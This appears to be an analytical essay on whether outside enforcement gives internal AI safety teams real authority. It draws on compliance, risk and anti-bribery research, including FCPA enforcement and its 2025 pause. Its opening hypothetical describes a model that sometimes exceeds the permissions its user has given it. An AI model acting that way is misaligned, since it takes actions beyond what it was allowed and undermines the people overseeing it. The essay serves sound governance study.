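# Does external enforcement give internal AI safety teams real authority?

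## What would it mean for an internal safety team to have authority?

An AI safety team is the group of employees at an AI company who assess whether a model is dangerous and recommend safeguards, a delay or a halt. Their position is comparable to that of the compliance officers, risk officers and internal auditors whom banks and other regulated companies have long employed, and whose job includes stopping their employer from breaking the law or taking on risks it cannot bear. All of these employees can give advice, but whether the company has to act on it depends partly on the company's internal rules and partly on what happens to the company if it ignores the advice.

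Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in two weeks. Its safety team finds that the model sometimes exceeds the permissions a user has given it, and asks for eight more weeks to find out why. The executive in charge of the product has read the results but wants to release on schedule because a rival is about to launch.

Disputes like this are now real. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model over safety concerns. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the move in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Two months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that researchers and employees feared executives would choose profit over safety. Her sources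 were anonymous. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

### Three lines of defence

Large companies commonly divide the control of risk among three groups, which bankers and auditors call the three lines of defence. The banking version is in *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of guidelines from the Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors. The first line is the business managers, who run the activity and are therefore responsible for the risks it creates. The second line is the risk function, which measures and limits those risks, and the compliance function, which makes sure the company follows the law and its own rules. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the arrangement works and report to the board of directors. For example,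 a lending manager proposes a large loan, a risk officer compares it with the bank's limits, a compliance officer checks that it is legal, and an auditor later checks whether those reviews took place.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, maintains a general version of the scheme for all industries. It revised this version in July 2026 and now addresses it primarily to boards in its *Statements of Position*. The scheme is widely used. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% of whom said their organisation used it. He found no good study of whether it reduces harm, only some evidence on internal audit on its own. The critics he discusses complain that risk staff are too close to the people who earn the profits, often understand the business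 less well than they do, and see only what they choose to show.

An AI safety team does not fit neatly into any one of the three lines. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is first-line work because it helps build the product, while testing the model for dangerous capabilities and advising against release is second-line work because it challenges the builders. Schuett thought technical safety teams could take on the second role but advised companies against giving it to them, partly because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He preferred the risk and legal departments, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. Under the Basel guidelines, risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run, and a safety team that certifies a safeguard it built has much the same conflict.

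*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes outside evaluators who test particular models, but found little evidence at the end of 2025 that anyone was providing assurance about company governance, which includes release gates, escalation and the power to override them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends an audit team that reports directly to the board, but acknowledges that senior management can capture such a team.

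### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A subordinate who is better informed than his superior can have real authority without formal authority. She can always overrule him, but if she knows little about the choice and he wants roughly what she wants, she does better to accept his recommendation than to pick blindly.

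In their model, the superior always has the formal right to decide. She learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. An informed superior chooses what she prefers, while an uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate therefore really decides with probability (1 − E) × e. If E were 0.2 and e were 0.7, for illustration, the superior would really decide 20% of the time and the subordinate 56%. In the other 24%, neither would know enough and nothing would go ahead.

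In this model, a subordinate who expects the superior to intervene puts less effort into gathering information, and if their aims differ widely, the subordinate gains by withholding information. An executive who routinely overrides her safety team should therefore expect to learn less from it.

Aghion and Tirole's model needs adjusting before it fits a release decision, though. In their model the subordinate makes the proposal, and they show that a superior with little time is more likely to approve it without checking it. At an AI company, the product side usually proposes the release and the safety team objects, so time pressure helps the people who want to release. That pressure is considerable: Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model release roughly every 110 days. Aghion and Tirole also assume that nothing happens when nobody knows enough. A company that releases unless somebody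 proves danger has reversed that default, so when nobody knows enough, the release goes ahead despite the safety team's objection.

Aghion and Tirole mention a remedy in a footnote. If one of the options would do real damage and a superior cannot tell which, she can still withhold approval until her subordinate produces evidence that his proposal is not the harmful one. An AI executive could likewise refuse to release any model without evidence of its safety. The remedy works only if she can verify the evidence. Test results on AI models only partly meet that condition because, as Barez told the Science Media Centre, testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation.

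A safety team can thus have influence without a veto, if executives depend on its knowledge and broadly share its aims. But a written right to block releases gives it little influence if the product side chooses which results the team sees, or if somebody can route a model around the review. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. This is one witness's account, but it illustrates how any such board's authority depends on who can grant exemptions and whether the board hears of them.

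Expert knowledge can also fail to reach the people with the right to decide. *The Effects of Communications and Organizational Structure on Compliance Management*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, describes a bank with $1 billion in assets and a capable, experienced compliance officer. The officer found real problems in reviews, assigned them to business managers and tracked them in a log, but the same problems kept coming back. Those managers also wrote the summaries that went to the board, so the directors often did not know how serious the problems were. Government examiners eventually noticed the repeat findings and downgraded the bank's compliance rating.

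Banking guidelines describe a role between advice and full control. The Basel Committee says that a bank should delay a new product until it has adequate processes for managing the risks, which is close to what the safety team in the example is asking for. The Committee also notes that some banks prefer to let the chief risk officer veto individual loans but not approve them, because an officer who has approved a loan is badly placed to criticise it afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a safety head who approves a model's launch.

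### What an objection weighs

Information cannot settle the opening example, because the executive has already read the results. What remains is the price of going ahead. On the standard economic view of deterrence, an objection backed by law carries weight with her when

p × F + R > G

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the violation, and F is the penalty. R is the expected cost of everything else the company might lose, such as its reputation or a licence, and G is the gain from going ahead. Enforcement intensity combines the chance and size of punishment.

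Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing eight weeks early is worth $100 million, the penalty is $400 million, the chance of punishment is 10%, and R is $30 million. The expected loss is 0.1 × 400 + 30, or $70 million, so she releases. If the chance of punishment doubles to 20%, the expected loss rises to 0.2 × 400 + 30, or $110 million, and she waits. Doubling the penalty to $800 million while keeping the chance at 10% also gives an expected loss of $110 million.

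Doubling p therefore raises the expected loss as much as doubling F, provided that R does not change. But R may rise with p. If customers leave only after a regulator has exposed the company, the $30 million represents a 10% chance of losing $300 million, and better detection raises it too. Doubling p would then bring the expected loss to 0.2 × (400 + 300), or $140 million, while doubling the fine would still bring it only to $110 million.

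The inequality is crude in ways that matter for AI. It includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that a court, a regulator or a customer makes the company pay for it. If the release breaks no law, p × F is zero however dangerous the model is. The inequality also treats the company as a single person, when the executive may earn a bonus from G and leave the shareholders to pay F. And it assumes that the executive cares only about money. An executive who shares the safety team's aims may delay the release even without the threat of a fine, so a delay alone isn't evidence that enforcement worked.

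### Signs of authority

Researchers cannot observe real authority directly. They look for traces of it, and every trace can mislead.

| Sign | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Rank | A company can create a senior title to satisfy outsiders and change no decision. |
| Pay | High pay may reflect scarce skills, and a bonus tied to profit gives the officer a reason to keep quiet. |
| Budget | A large staff may spend its time on paperwork, or on research with no bearing on releases. |
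| Access to the board | The officer may get ten minutes a year, with the executives in the room. |
| Protection from dismissal | Executives can leave an officer in post and stop sharing information. |
| Decisions changed | Staff may never raise the objections they expect to lose. |
| Losses avoided | Careful companies may hire strong officers and would have lost less anyway. |

The first five signs are mostly matters of formal design, and a supervisor can ask for them. The Basel Committee says a chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet it without executives present. The board or that committee should also approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If the officer loses the post, the bank should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A bank could meet all these conditions and still not consult the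 officer until a deal is done.

Changed decisions are a closer measure of real authority, but they are harder to count. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship. A safety team that wins ten objections out of ten may be powerful, or it may have raised only the ten that the executive was ready to accept. The count can also understate a team's power, because product managers who fear a refusal may never propose the risky release, and a powerful team would then show no vetoes. Aghion and Tirole also suggest using questionnaires, checking whom the decisions benefit, and finding out whose favor colleagues seek. In the case of OpenAI's halted model, for example, the outcome is public, but it doesn't show whether a safety team prevailed over reluctant executives or everyone agreed from the start.

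Losses are probably the least useful measure for AI, though they are the most tempting. Bad loans show up in a bank's accounts within a few years. But if a developer's models carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the developer would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, even if its safety team achieved nothing.

### Three kinds of outside rule

Different outside rules change different terms of the inequality. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can penalise a company for breaking. AI companies' safety frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them, and these frameworks began as voluntary commitments. With no penalty, p × F is zero and only R counts against the gain. In the invented example, R is $30 million and the gain is $100 million, so the safety team loses unless the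 executive already agrees with it.

A disclosure law penalises silence or false statements, so a company can publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway without breaking it. The law can still raise R indirectly, because customers, investors and journalists learn what the safety team found. It may also give the team some influence over what the company publishes, since executives need someone to tell them what they can truthfully say about the tests.

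Other laws let an authority inspect a company or forbid a release. Inspection raises p and lets someone besides the company's leaders read the safety team's findings, as examiners did for the compliance officer whose board never heard the bad news. Blocking a release removes G, the gain the company would otherwise weigh against a possible fine.

Actual rules mix these types. Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Gomez and colleagues explain that those that sign must assign responsibility for assessing their own risk processes and report the results to their board or an equivalent body. An authority with the legal power to forbid can still lack control. If it has no staff who can read the test results, it is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior and is likely to approve what the company proposes.

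## Does tougher enforcement change what companies do inside?

If an objection carries more weight when punishment is more likely, companies should behave differently once prosecutors start to apply a long-neglected law. Foreign bribery is a good test case. Prosecutors began to use the main American law against it widely only after 28 years, so researchers can compare how companies behaved before and after.

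A company can respond to tougher enforcement by spending more on compliance, tightening its controls (the checks that stop or record an improper payment), breaking the law less often, or giving compliance officers more influence over its decisions. Researchers mostly measure controls and lawbreaking, which show up in accounts, court files and newspapers. Hardly anyone measures influence over decisions, although that is what a safety team needs.

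### Foreign bribery after 2005

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. It also requires companies with securities registered in the United States to keep accurate books and maintain controls that can detect bribes. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, count only 53 successful prosecutions up to 2004, with virtually none against foreign companies. More than 300 followed in the next 15 years, over a third of them against foreign companies.

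Christensen and colleagues link the timing to a broader legal definition of bribery, stricter scrutiny of internal controls after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and foreign governments' new willingness to cooperate. Prosecutors had also begun to use deferred prosecution agreements, in which they postpone prosecution and the company typically pays a penalty and promises reforms. Enforcement therefore changed far more than the law itself did.

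Since 2005 the authorities have won more cases against listed companies under the Act's accounting rules than under its ban on bribery. They can prove a civil violation of the accounting rules without proving intent. A company can therefore face a penalty for weak controls even if nobody can show that its managers knew about a bribe. This should help a compliance officer asking for better controls.

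Christensen and colleagues compared companies within reach of US prosecutors with companies mostly outside it. A foreign company is within reach if, for example, it lists its shares in New York or has a substantial US business. After enforcement rose, foreign companies within reach cut their capital spending in countries with a high risk of corruption by about 16% relative to those outside it. The comparison helps isolate the effect of enforcement because other changes around 2005, including new accounting standards in many countries, affected both groups.

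Whole countries show the same pattern. Direct investment in high-risk countries from the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) fell by about 2.9% as a share of the investing country's output. The fall was similar whether or not the investing country enforced its own bribery law, which suggests that American enforcement was responsible.

A company's investments reveal little about how it works inside, but two findings from Christensen and colleagues are more informative. Companies subject to the FCPA that were buying businesses in high-risk countries lengthened their checks on the target by 34%, or about 43 days, relative to other buyers. Companies already operating in high-risk countries reported weaknesses in their internal controls at a rate 7.5 percentage points lower than companies with no operations there. They also corrected their accounts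 for clerical and bookkeeping errors slightly less often.

The 43 days are the most suggestive number here for an AI safety team, because the team in the opening example asked for extra time before a decision that is hard to reverse. Somebody at these companies argued successfully for waiting, though the data cannot show whether it was a compliance officer, a lawyer or the chief executive. The figures on controls are harder to interpret because companies report their own weaknesses, so a lower count can mean better controls or a less thorough search.

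Companies also responded partly by retreating from high-risk countries. Those whose structure made good controls difficult cut their capital spending there by 26% more than companies that could set up controls more easily. Leaving a risky market reduces the chance of a violation, but it doesn't give the compliance function any more say over the remaining business.

*Causes and Consequences of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts* (Healy and Serafeim, 2012) looked at policies instead. It used the scores that the campaign group Transparency International gave 480 large companies in 2007 for what they disclosed about fighting corruption. Half the points were for management systems such as training, whistleblower channels and monitoring of breaches. The rest were for policies and strategy, which companies can more easily adopt for show. Scores were higher at companies that came from countries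 with stronger enforcement of corruption laws, had US listings, or had recently faced an enforcement action.

To test whether the policies meant anything, Healy and Serafeim predicted each company's score from its country, industry and legal exposure, then followed the companies that had scored well above or below that prediction. Those that had scored well above it attracted fewer press allegations of corruption over the next three years, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier allegations.

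High scorers also appear to have given up business. In their more corrupt markets, companies with weak efforts increased sales faster over three years than companies with strong efforts. Healy and Serafeim put the gap at 12.3% to 15.9%, depending on how they classified the markets, and found no such gap in cleaner markets. But the extra sales came with falling returns on equity, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the companies' value. Shareholders might therefore be indifferent to a strong programme, but a sales manager with a revenue target would still resent it.

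I would put less weight on this study than on Christensen and colleagues' work.

Healy and Serafeim's study rests on a single year of ratings, and no outside event changed the companies' efforts. Managers who dislike bribery may write strong policies and also refuse to bribe, in which case the policies do nothing. Healy and Serafeim acknowledge that the ratings capture what companies disclose. One multinational told Transparency International that it had strong policies it preferred not to publish, but several years later investigators found its policies and controls weak.

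### What compliance officers say

Compliance officers name the threat of prosecution as a main reason for their companies' anti-corruption programmes, though usually alongside reputation. The OECD's *Corporate Anti-corruption Compliance Drivers, Mechanisms and Ideas for Change* (2020) draws on a questionnaire answered in late 2019 by 130 people from companies in 28 countries, and on interviews with 15 of them. Nearly four in five of the 130 worked in legal or compliance roles. Of the 124 whose companies had an anti-corruption programme, 81% called avoiding prosecution or other legal action a significant or very significant reason for setting it up, and 89% said the same of protecting the company's reputation. When 60 of them named the strongest reason, 35 included reputation and 19 included prosecution.

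The two motives are hard to separate. Several respondents had learned how damaging a scandal can be by watching prosecutors pursue their competitors, and one compliance lawyer said their company was too small to bear the cost of a prosecution or settlement. This overlap is the part of R that rises with p in the earlier inequality.

This survey cannot show that enforcement creates programmes. Among respondents who said their country had enforced its foreign-bribery law, 94 of 98 had a programme, but so did 16 of the 17 who said theirs had not. Companies without programmes have little reason to answer a questionnaire about them, as the OECD points out, and foreign prosecutors can pursue many companies whose own governments don't enforce the law. The answers also concern why a programme exists, not whether executives listen to the people who run it.

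The OECD's later study, *Companies' assessments of anti-corruption compliance* (2025), comes closer to that question. Some of the companies consulted had been through a monitorship, in which an outside expert checks a company's reforms after a settlement. They found it hard and wanted to avoid another, but said it forced them to test their programmes and often brought strong support from leaders and adequate resources. A representative of another company suspected that its programme was difficult to enforce internally partly because the company had never had a corruption case. This evidence comes from a small number of compliance staff describing their own importance. Still, it suggests that compliance teams can gain influence after the misconduct has happened, when executives have seen what a prosecutor can do.

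Fear of sanctions also shapes which risks the programmes target. Companies told the OECD that guidance and cases from the American, French and British authorities had been especially influential, and at least one large company designed its programme around the most common FCPA cases. This is a sensible way to avoid penalties for the kinds of violations already prosecuted, but it is less useful against risks that no prosecutor has yet described.

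The OECD's main warning is that the way companies judge their programmes may discourage staff from reporting problems. One company representative defined an effective programme as one with no serious incident that the company would have to disclose. Under that definition, an employee who reports a suspicious payment makes the programme look worse, so staff may learn to keep near misses to themselves. Root Martinez and Carrasco add in *A Reflection on the OECD's Report (Part I)* that many companies did not share their measures of success with the OECD, and those that did mostly counted activities, such as the number of training sessions. Root Martinez was the lead consultant on the OECD project, so their account is not independent confirmation.

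### Promises to self-police

Governments sometimes offer leniency to companies that promise to find and correct their own violations. The risk is symbolic compliance, where a company sets up an office, policy or procedure that satisfies outsiders but doesn't change its decisions. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when such promises led to real improvement, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

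The promises came through an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that reduces penalties for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel's earlier article, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that plants were more likely to come forward if they had recently been inspected or faced an enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger plants also came forward more often.

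Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. This may be because a company under threat can ease the pressure just by making a promise, whereas regular inspections continue afterward. Inspections also reassure a careful plant that its rivals are not saving money by cheating. Short and Toffel argue that motives explain the difference, because heavy-handed threats can undermine a company's sense that it ought to obey, while surveillance can support it.

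Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. They may have lacked the staff and routines to do so, or wanted only the leniency. Self-policing therefore worked least well at the plants where regulators most needed it, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement. One weakness of their study is that plants were not randomly assigned, so those that promised under threat may differ in other ways from those that volunteered. The study also measured compliance, so it doesn't show whether environmental managers at the successful plants had gained any power over production.

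The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of self-regulation that at first had no outside checks. The industry's American trade association launched it in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes of conduct covering areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In its early years, the programme had no independent verification and no explicit sanctions for members who ignored the codes.

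King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the programme, allowing for differences in size and industry. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that companies could use the programme's reputation to hide poor performance, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

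In two articles published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that plants in Responsible Care polluted more than comparable plants outside it but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. If so, voluntary promises may work tolerably well at preventing losses to the company but poorly at preventing harm to others.

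The two programmes are hard to compare directly because Short and Toffel studied compliance with a law, while many of the emissions in King and Lenox's data were legal. But both sets of results fit the view that a promise needs continuing outside observation, and neither supports treating the promise itself as evidence of change.

### The 2025 pause

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice (DOJ) to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days while it reviewed its policy. The pause allows a test of whether enforcement had supported compliance staff, because if it had, their position should weaken when enforcement stops.

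Enforcement fell steeply but did not stop. Just Security's *A Year Later*, by a former US anti-corruption coordinator, reports that the pause lasted 118 days and that the review ended about half of the active investigations. Under new guidelines issued in June, prosecutors were to concentrate on cases involving cartels, harm to identifiable American companies, national security or clear evidence of individual corrupt intent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act through civil cases, brought none in 2025. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) describes enforcement as almost non-existent in the first three quarters of 2025. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration’s Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) records that some cases continued even during the pause. Prosecutors dropped others, including one against two former executives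 of the technology company Cognizant.

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025), in *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, examined 261 companies with US-traded securities that had previously faced FCPA investigations or enforcement. On the day of the order, the companies' shares returned 0.69 percentage points more than predicted from earlier share prices. Crippa and colleagues also assembled a group of 236 similar companies that had never been FCPA targets, to check that the order had not lifted all multinationals. Companies with ongoing investigations gained most, as Rubenfeld (2025) reported in *Investors saw less risk in 'corrupt' companies*.

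The average past target gained about $160 million in market value, slightly more than the average FCPA fine of $150 million. Avoided fines alone can hardly explain that gain. Crippa and colleagues report that more than 40% of FCPA actions precede another action against the same company within ten years, but avoiding a 40% chance of an average fine is worth only $60 million. Investors may have expected larger fines than average, or counted savings on investigations and profits from contracts won with bribes. A few very large companies also raised the average gain. The study measures what investors expected, not whether any company bribed more or listened less to its compliance officers.

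There is little evidence on whether tougher enforcement changes what companies do internally. No public figures appear to compare compliance budgets or staff numbers before and after the pause. Most of the available evidence comes from law firms and the trade press, and law firms have an interest in the answer because they sell compliance advice and defend companies under investigation.

World Law Group's *Compliance Enforcement Trends and the Current State of Preventive Measures* (2025) summarises an October 2025 discussion among member firms. Participants described smaller budgets, a slowdown in preventive work and fewer large internal investigations, and said that small and mid-sized German companies were hesitating to invest. These accounts may partly reflect what clients spend on outside lawyers, which a company could reduce without cutting its own compliance staff.

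Trade reports from 2026 suggest the same thing. Anti-Corruption Report's *2025 in Review*, which draws on interviews with defence lawyers, says that many companies were adjusting their programmes to the new enforcement climate. Its *How CCOs Can Make the Case for Compliance in Trump 2.0* covers a March 2026 panel at which experts advised chief compliance officers on defending their budgets and managing with fewer resources. Their suggestions included sharing staff with other departments and using AI agents. According to the article, many corporate leaders were still thinking of the pause in enforcement nine months after it had ended. If so, executives respond to the enforcement they remember from the headlines, and a compliance officer's position can stay weak even after enforcement resumes.

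Larger surveys have not filled the gap. White & Case's *2025 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2025) collected answers from 265 senior compliance, legal and risk professionals, but none of its chapters is about budgets or staffing. They cover AI, employees' use of unofficial messaging channels, incentives and voluntary disclosure. White & Case is also a law firm with compliance clients.

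Three days after the order, Nicodemus (2025) reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that experts were telling compliance officers to drop messages based on fear and argue instead that ethical conduct makes business sense. The advice is a small piece of evidence, but it implies that some of compliance officers' influence had come from fear of prosecutors. It doesn't show how well the business argument works on an executive who has a contract to win.

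Companies might have changed little so far because bribery can be prosecuted years after it happens. The FCPA has a five-year limitation period, according to compliance professionals cited in Just Security's article, so a bribe paid in 2026 could lead to charges in 2031, two years into the next president's term. Some cases have reached back further. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Takeaways from the Pause on Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* mentions a settlement with the commodity trader Trafigura over conduct 10 to 21 years old. In October 2026 a former sales manager at an aircraft-maintenance company pleaded guilty in a bribery case that his employer had settled in 2012, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

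Other governments continued to enforce their laws. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026) describes rising enforcement against companies, though progress varied by country. The pause therefore lowered p only temporarily and in one country, which makes it a weaker test than a permanent repeal. If companies made no visible internal changes, that would not show that enforcement is unimportant.

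American officials have since sent mixed signals. In late October 2026, Tysen Duva, the head of the DOJ's Criminal Division, urged boards and executives to give compliance ample resources (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). That same week, Jaeger (2026), in *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*, reported a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that covers investigations, lawsuits and settlements of many kinds, not only bribery. An executive could use these reports to justify either a larger or a smaller compliance budget for next year.

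A Just Security article argues that the problem was always companies that take compliance seriously only when they face a real risk of being caught, which matches Short and Toffel's finding about plants with poor records. These are probably the companies to watch, rather than those whose compliance officers attend conferences. The article suggests tracking how many companies report their own violations to the DOJ. Self-reporting is costly, and a compliance officer may favour it while a sales executive opposes it, so a decline could reveal a loss of influence that would not show up in budgets. The 2025 figures cannot show a decline yet, because two of that year's three corporate FCPA settlements began with reports made in earlier years.

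## Does it matter whom the officer reports to?

When a compliance officer wants to report a bribe to the authorities and a sales executive doesn't, the outcome depends partly on who hears the officer's side. A reporting line determines who hears bad news first, who can soften it before it goes higher, and who can dismiss the officer or cut their pay. Different people can hold these powers, so an officer can brief the board every quarter and still depend on the chief executive for a bonus. An article in Compliance Week distinguishes informational reporting, which covers written reports and presentations, from administrative reporting, which covers daily supervision, goals and pay.

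Consumer Compliance Outlook describes a $1 billion bank where managers told the board about the problems a capable compliance officer had found in their departments. Suppose the officer finds a batch of loans with faulty paperwork. The board expects the lending manager to cooperate, but the manager has targets to meet and tells the directors that the problem is minor. The manager doesn't fix it, and the officer finds it again a year later.

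Now suppose the officer writes the report to the board. The directors learn that the problem is old and can ask the manager why it hasn't been fixed. The manager still decides whether to fix it, but ignoring the officer is more awkward. The Federal Reserve article recommends reports detailed enough to alert the board to severe or repeated problems, along with incentives for managers to correct them, but neither measure gives the officer a veto.

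Information can also get lost on its way to the board without anyone having a motive to hide it. At a $600 million bank in the same article, the compliance officer reported to a chief risk officer, who reported to the board. The compliance officer told the risk officer little, and the risk officer gave the directors only high-level summaries. The bank's mortgage division was growing fast, and its staff told examiners that the compliance officer checked its lending for discrimination. The officer's checks did not cover the division, and the board did not know about the risk.

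A direct line to the board would not have helped a third bank, where compliance staff had little part in setting up a new overdraft programme. They misunderstood how the software calculated fees and gave examiners a wrong answer, which they would also have given the board.

Senior managers can take dangerous risks even after an accurate warning. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli recount how David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans but could not restrain them.

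### Should compliance answer to the general counsel?

Much of the argument about reporting lines concerns the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Joseph Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, cites 2024 figures from the recruiting firm BarkerGilmore showing that 53% of chief compliance officers at public companies reported to the general counsel, 30% to the chief executive and 1% to the board.

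The case for separating the two jobs is that a general counsel defends the company, while a compliance officer looks for its violations. Burke gives the example of a compliance officer who wants to disclose a possible violation when the general counsel would rather stay silent and see whether anything comes of it. If the officer reports to the general counsel, the general counsel decides, and the chief executive may never learn that they disagreed.

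The US health department's inspector general has for years advised drug companies not to place compliance under the general counsel or the finance chief, arguing that separation creates checks and balances. In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Tenet Healthcare, whose general counsel was also its chief compliance officer. LexisNexis' *Empowering the Chief Compliance Officer* (2013) quotes his letter: "It doesn't take a pig farmer from Iowa to smell the stench of conflict". A later settlement required Pfizer's chief compliance officer to report directly to the chief executive instead of the general counsel.

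In *Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer* (2010), Heineman, formerly General Electric's top lawyer, mentioned that settlement but argued for a more limited compliance role. According to Burke, Heineman saw compliance mainly as managing processes, and wanted advice that required judgment to come from a general counsel with long experience and the chief executive's trust. Donna Boehme, a compliance consultant, replied in an open letter, *The real "happy marriage" between the GC and compliance officer* (2012), that most of the skills compliance needs have nothing to do with law.

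A stronger argument against separation is that it can leave the officer with less influence. The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016) draws on interviews with 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large American companies. Companies that separate compliance from legal often just promote one of the general counsel's deputies to run a small new department that costs money. The chief executive may keep listening to the general counsel instead. Colleagues may also start to avoid the new officer, because conversations with compliance are not confidential in the way legal advice is. An officer who isn't invited to meetings learns about problems late, no matter how senior the officer's boss is.

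The article also cites research by Robert Rosen, Christine Parker and a colleague, who found that companies with a lawyer in charge of compliance felt more closely watched and feared violations more. So a lawyer may raise the executives' estimate of p, the chance of punishment in the earlier inequality. The researchers also found lawyers less skilled than other professionals at designing programmes that prevent violations.

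Each side is largely arguing for its own profession, and neither has much evidence about violations. Burke cites a survey by the trade site Corporate Compliance Insights in which 27% of compliance officers who reported to the legal department called that arrangement ineffective, more than double the rate for any other reporting arrangement. The survey measures compliance officers' opinions of working for lawyers. The Practice draws on interviews with a small, non-random sample and uses them to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

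Boozang and Glynn (2018) conclude in *The Role and Place of Compliance Within Life Sciences* that separation makes a compliance officer more likely to be independent, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. They put more weight on whether the officer can see all the relevant information, reach decision-makers, hire outside lawyers and approve how the company resolves a violation. An association of pharmaceutical compliance professionals funded their work, though they say it had no control over the content.

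One compromise is to separate administrative from informational reporting, so that the general counsel supervises the officer from day to day but cannot filter what the officer tells the board. This keeps the general counsel from editing bad news but leaves them in control of the officer's pay. The conflict is probably sharpest over whether to disclose something. An AI safety team under the general counsel would face it whenever a test result was alarming enough to matter in court.

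### Measuring a risk officer's standing

The Federal Reserve's cases come from banks where examiners had already found a problem. Ellul and Yerramilli instead compared 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They asked whether banks with strong risk functions took fewer dangerous risks, or whether banks complied only symbolically, appointing risk officers to please their supervisors while leaving the power with traders and executives.

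From the companies' annual filings they recorded six features for each bank in each year.

| Feature | What counts | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer present | The bank has a chief risk officer or an equivalent | 81% |
| Executive rank | The risk officer is an executive officer | 40% |
| Top-five pay | The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
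| Relative pay | The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| Experienced committee | At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 31% |
| Active committee | The risk committee met more often than the average bank's | 44% |

Ellul and Yerramilli left out the officer's shares and options because a risk officer whose pay depends on the share price has less reason to restrain anyone. Most of the pay figures are estimates, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and most risk officers were not among them. In those cases Ellul and Yerramilli took the fifth-highest earner's pay as a percentage of the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. For banks with no risk officer they used the finance chief's pay, or the same estimate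 if that was not public. The resulting figures are probably too high. They argue that this makes a link between relative pay and lower risk harder to find, and their results grew stronger when they counted relative pay as zero at banks without a risk officer.

The Risk Management Index combines the six features into a weighted sum:

RMI = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is one of the features, and each w is its weight. Ellul and Yerramilli obtained the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation among banks. If banks with well-paid risk officers also tend to have high-ranking ones and busy committees, those features get large weights. The researchers didn't have to decide which features matter most, and because the method doesn't use data on losses, they could not have picked the weights to fit the crisis. But a large weight means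 only that a feature tends to accompany the others, not that it makes a bank safer.

To test the index, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its tail risk and bad loans in 2007 and 2008. They measured tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. They counted loans as bad if they were at least 90 days overdue or no longer earning interest, and measured them as a share of assets. The comparison adjusted for size, profitability, capital, earlier bad loans, and reliance on deposits and lending.

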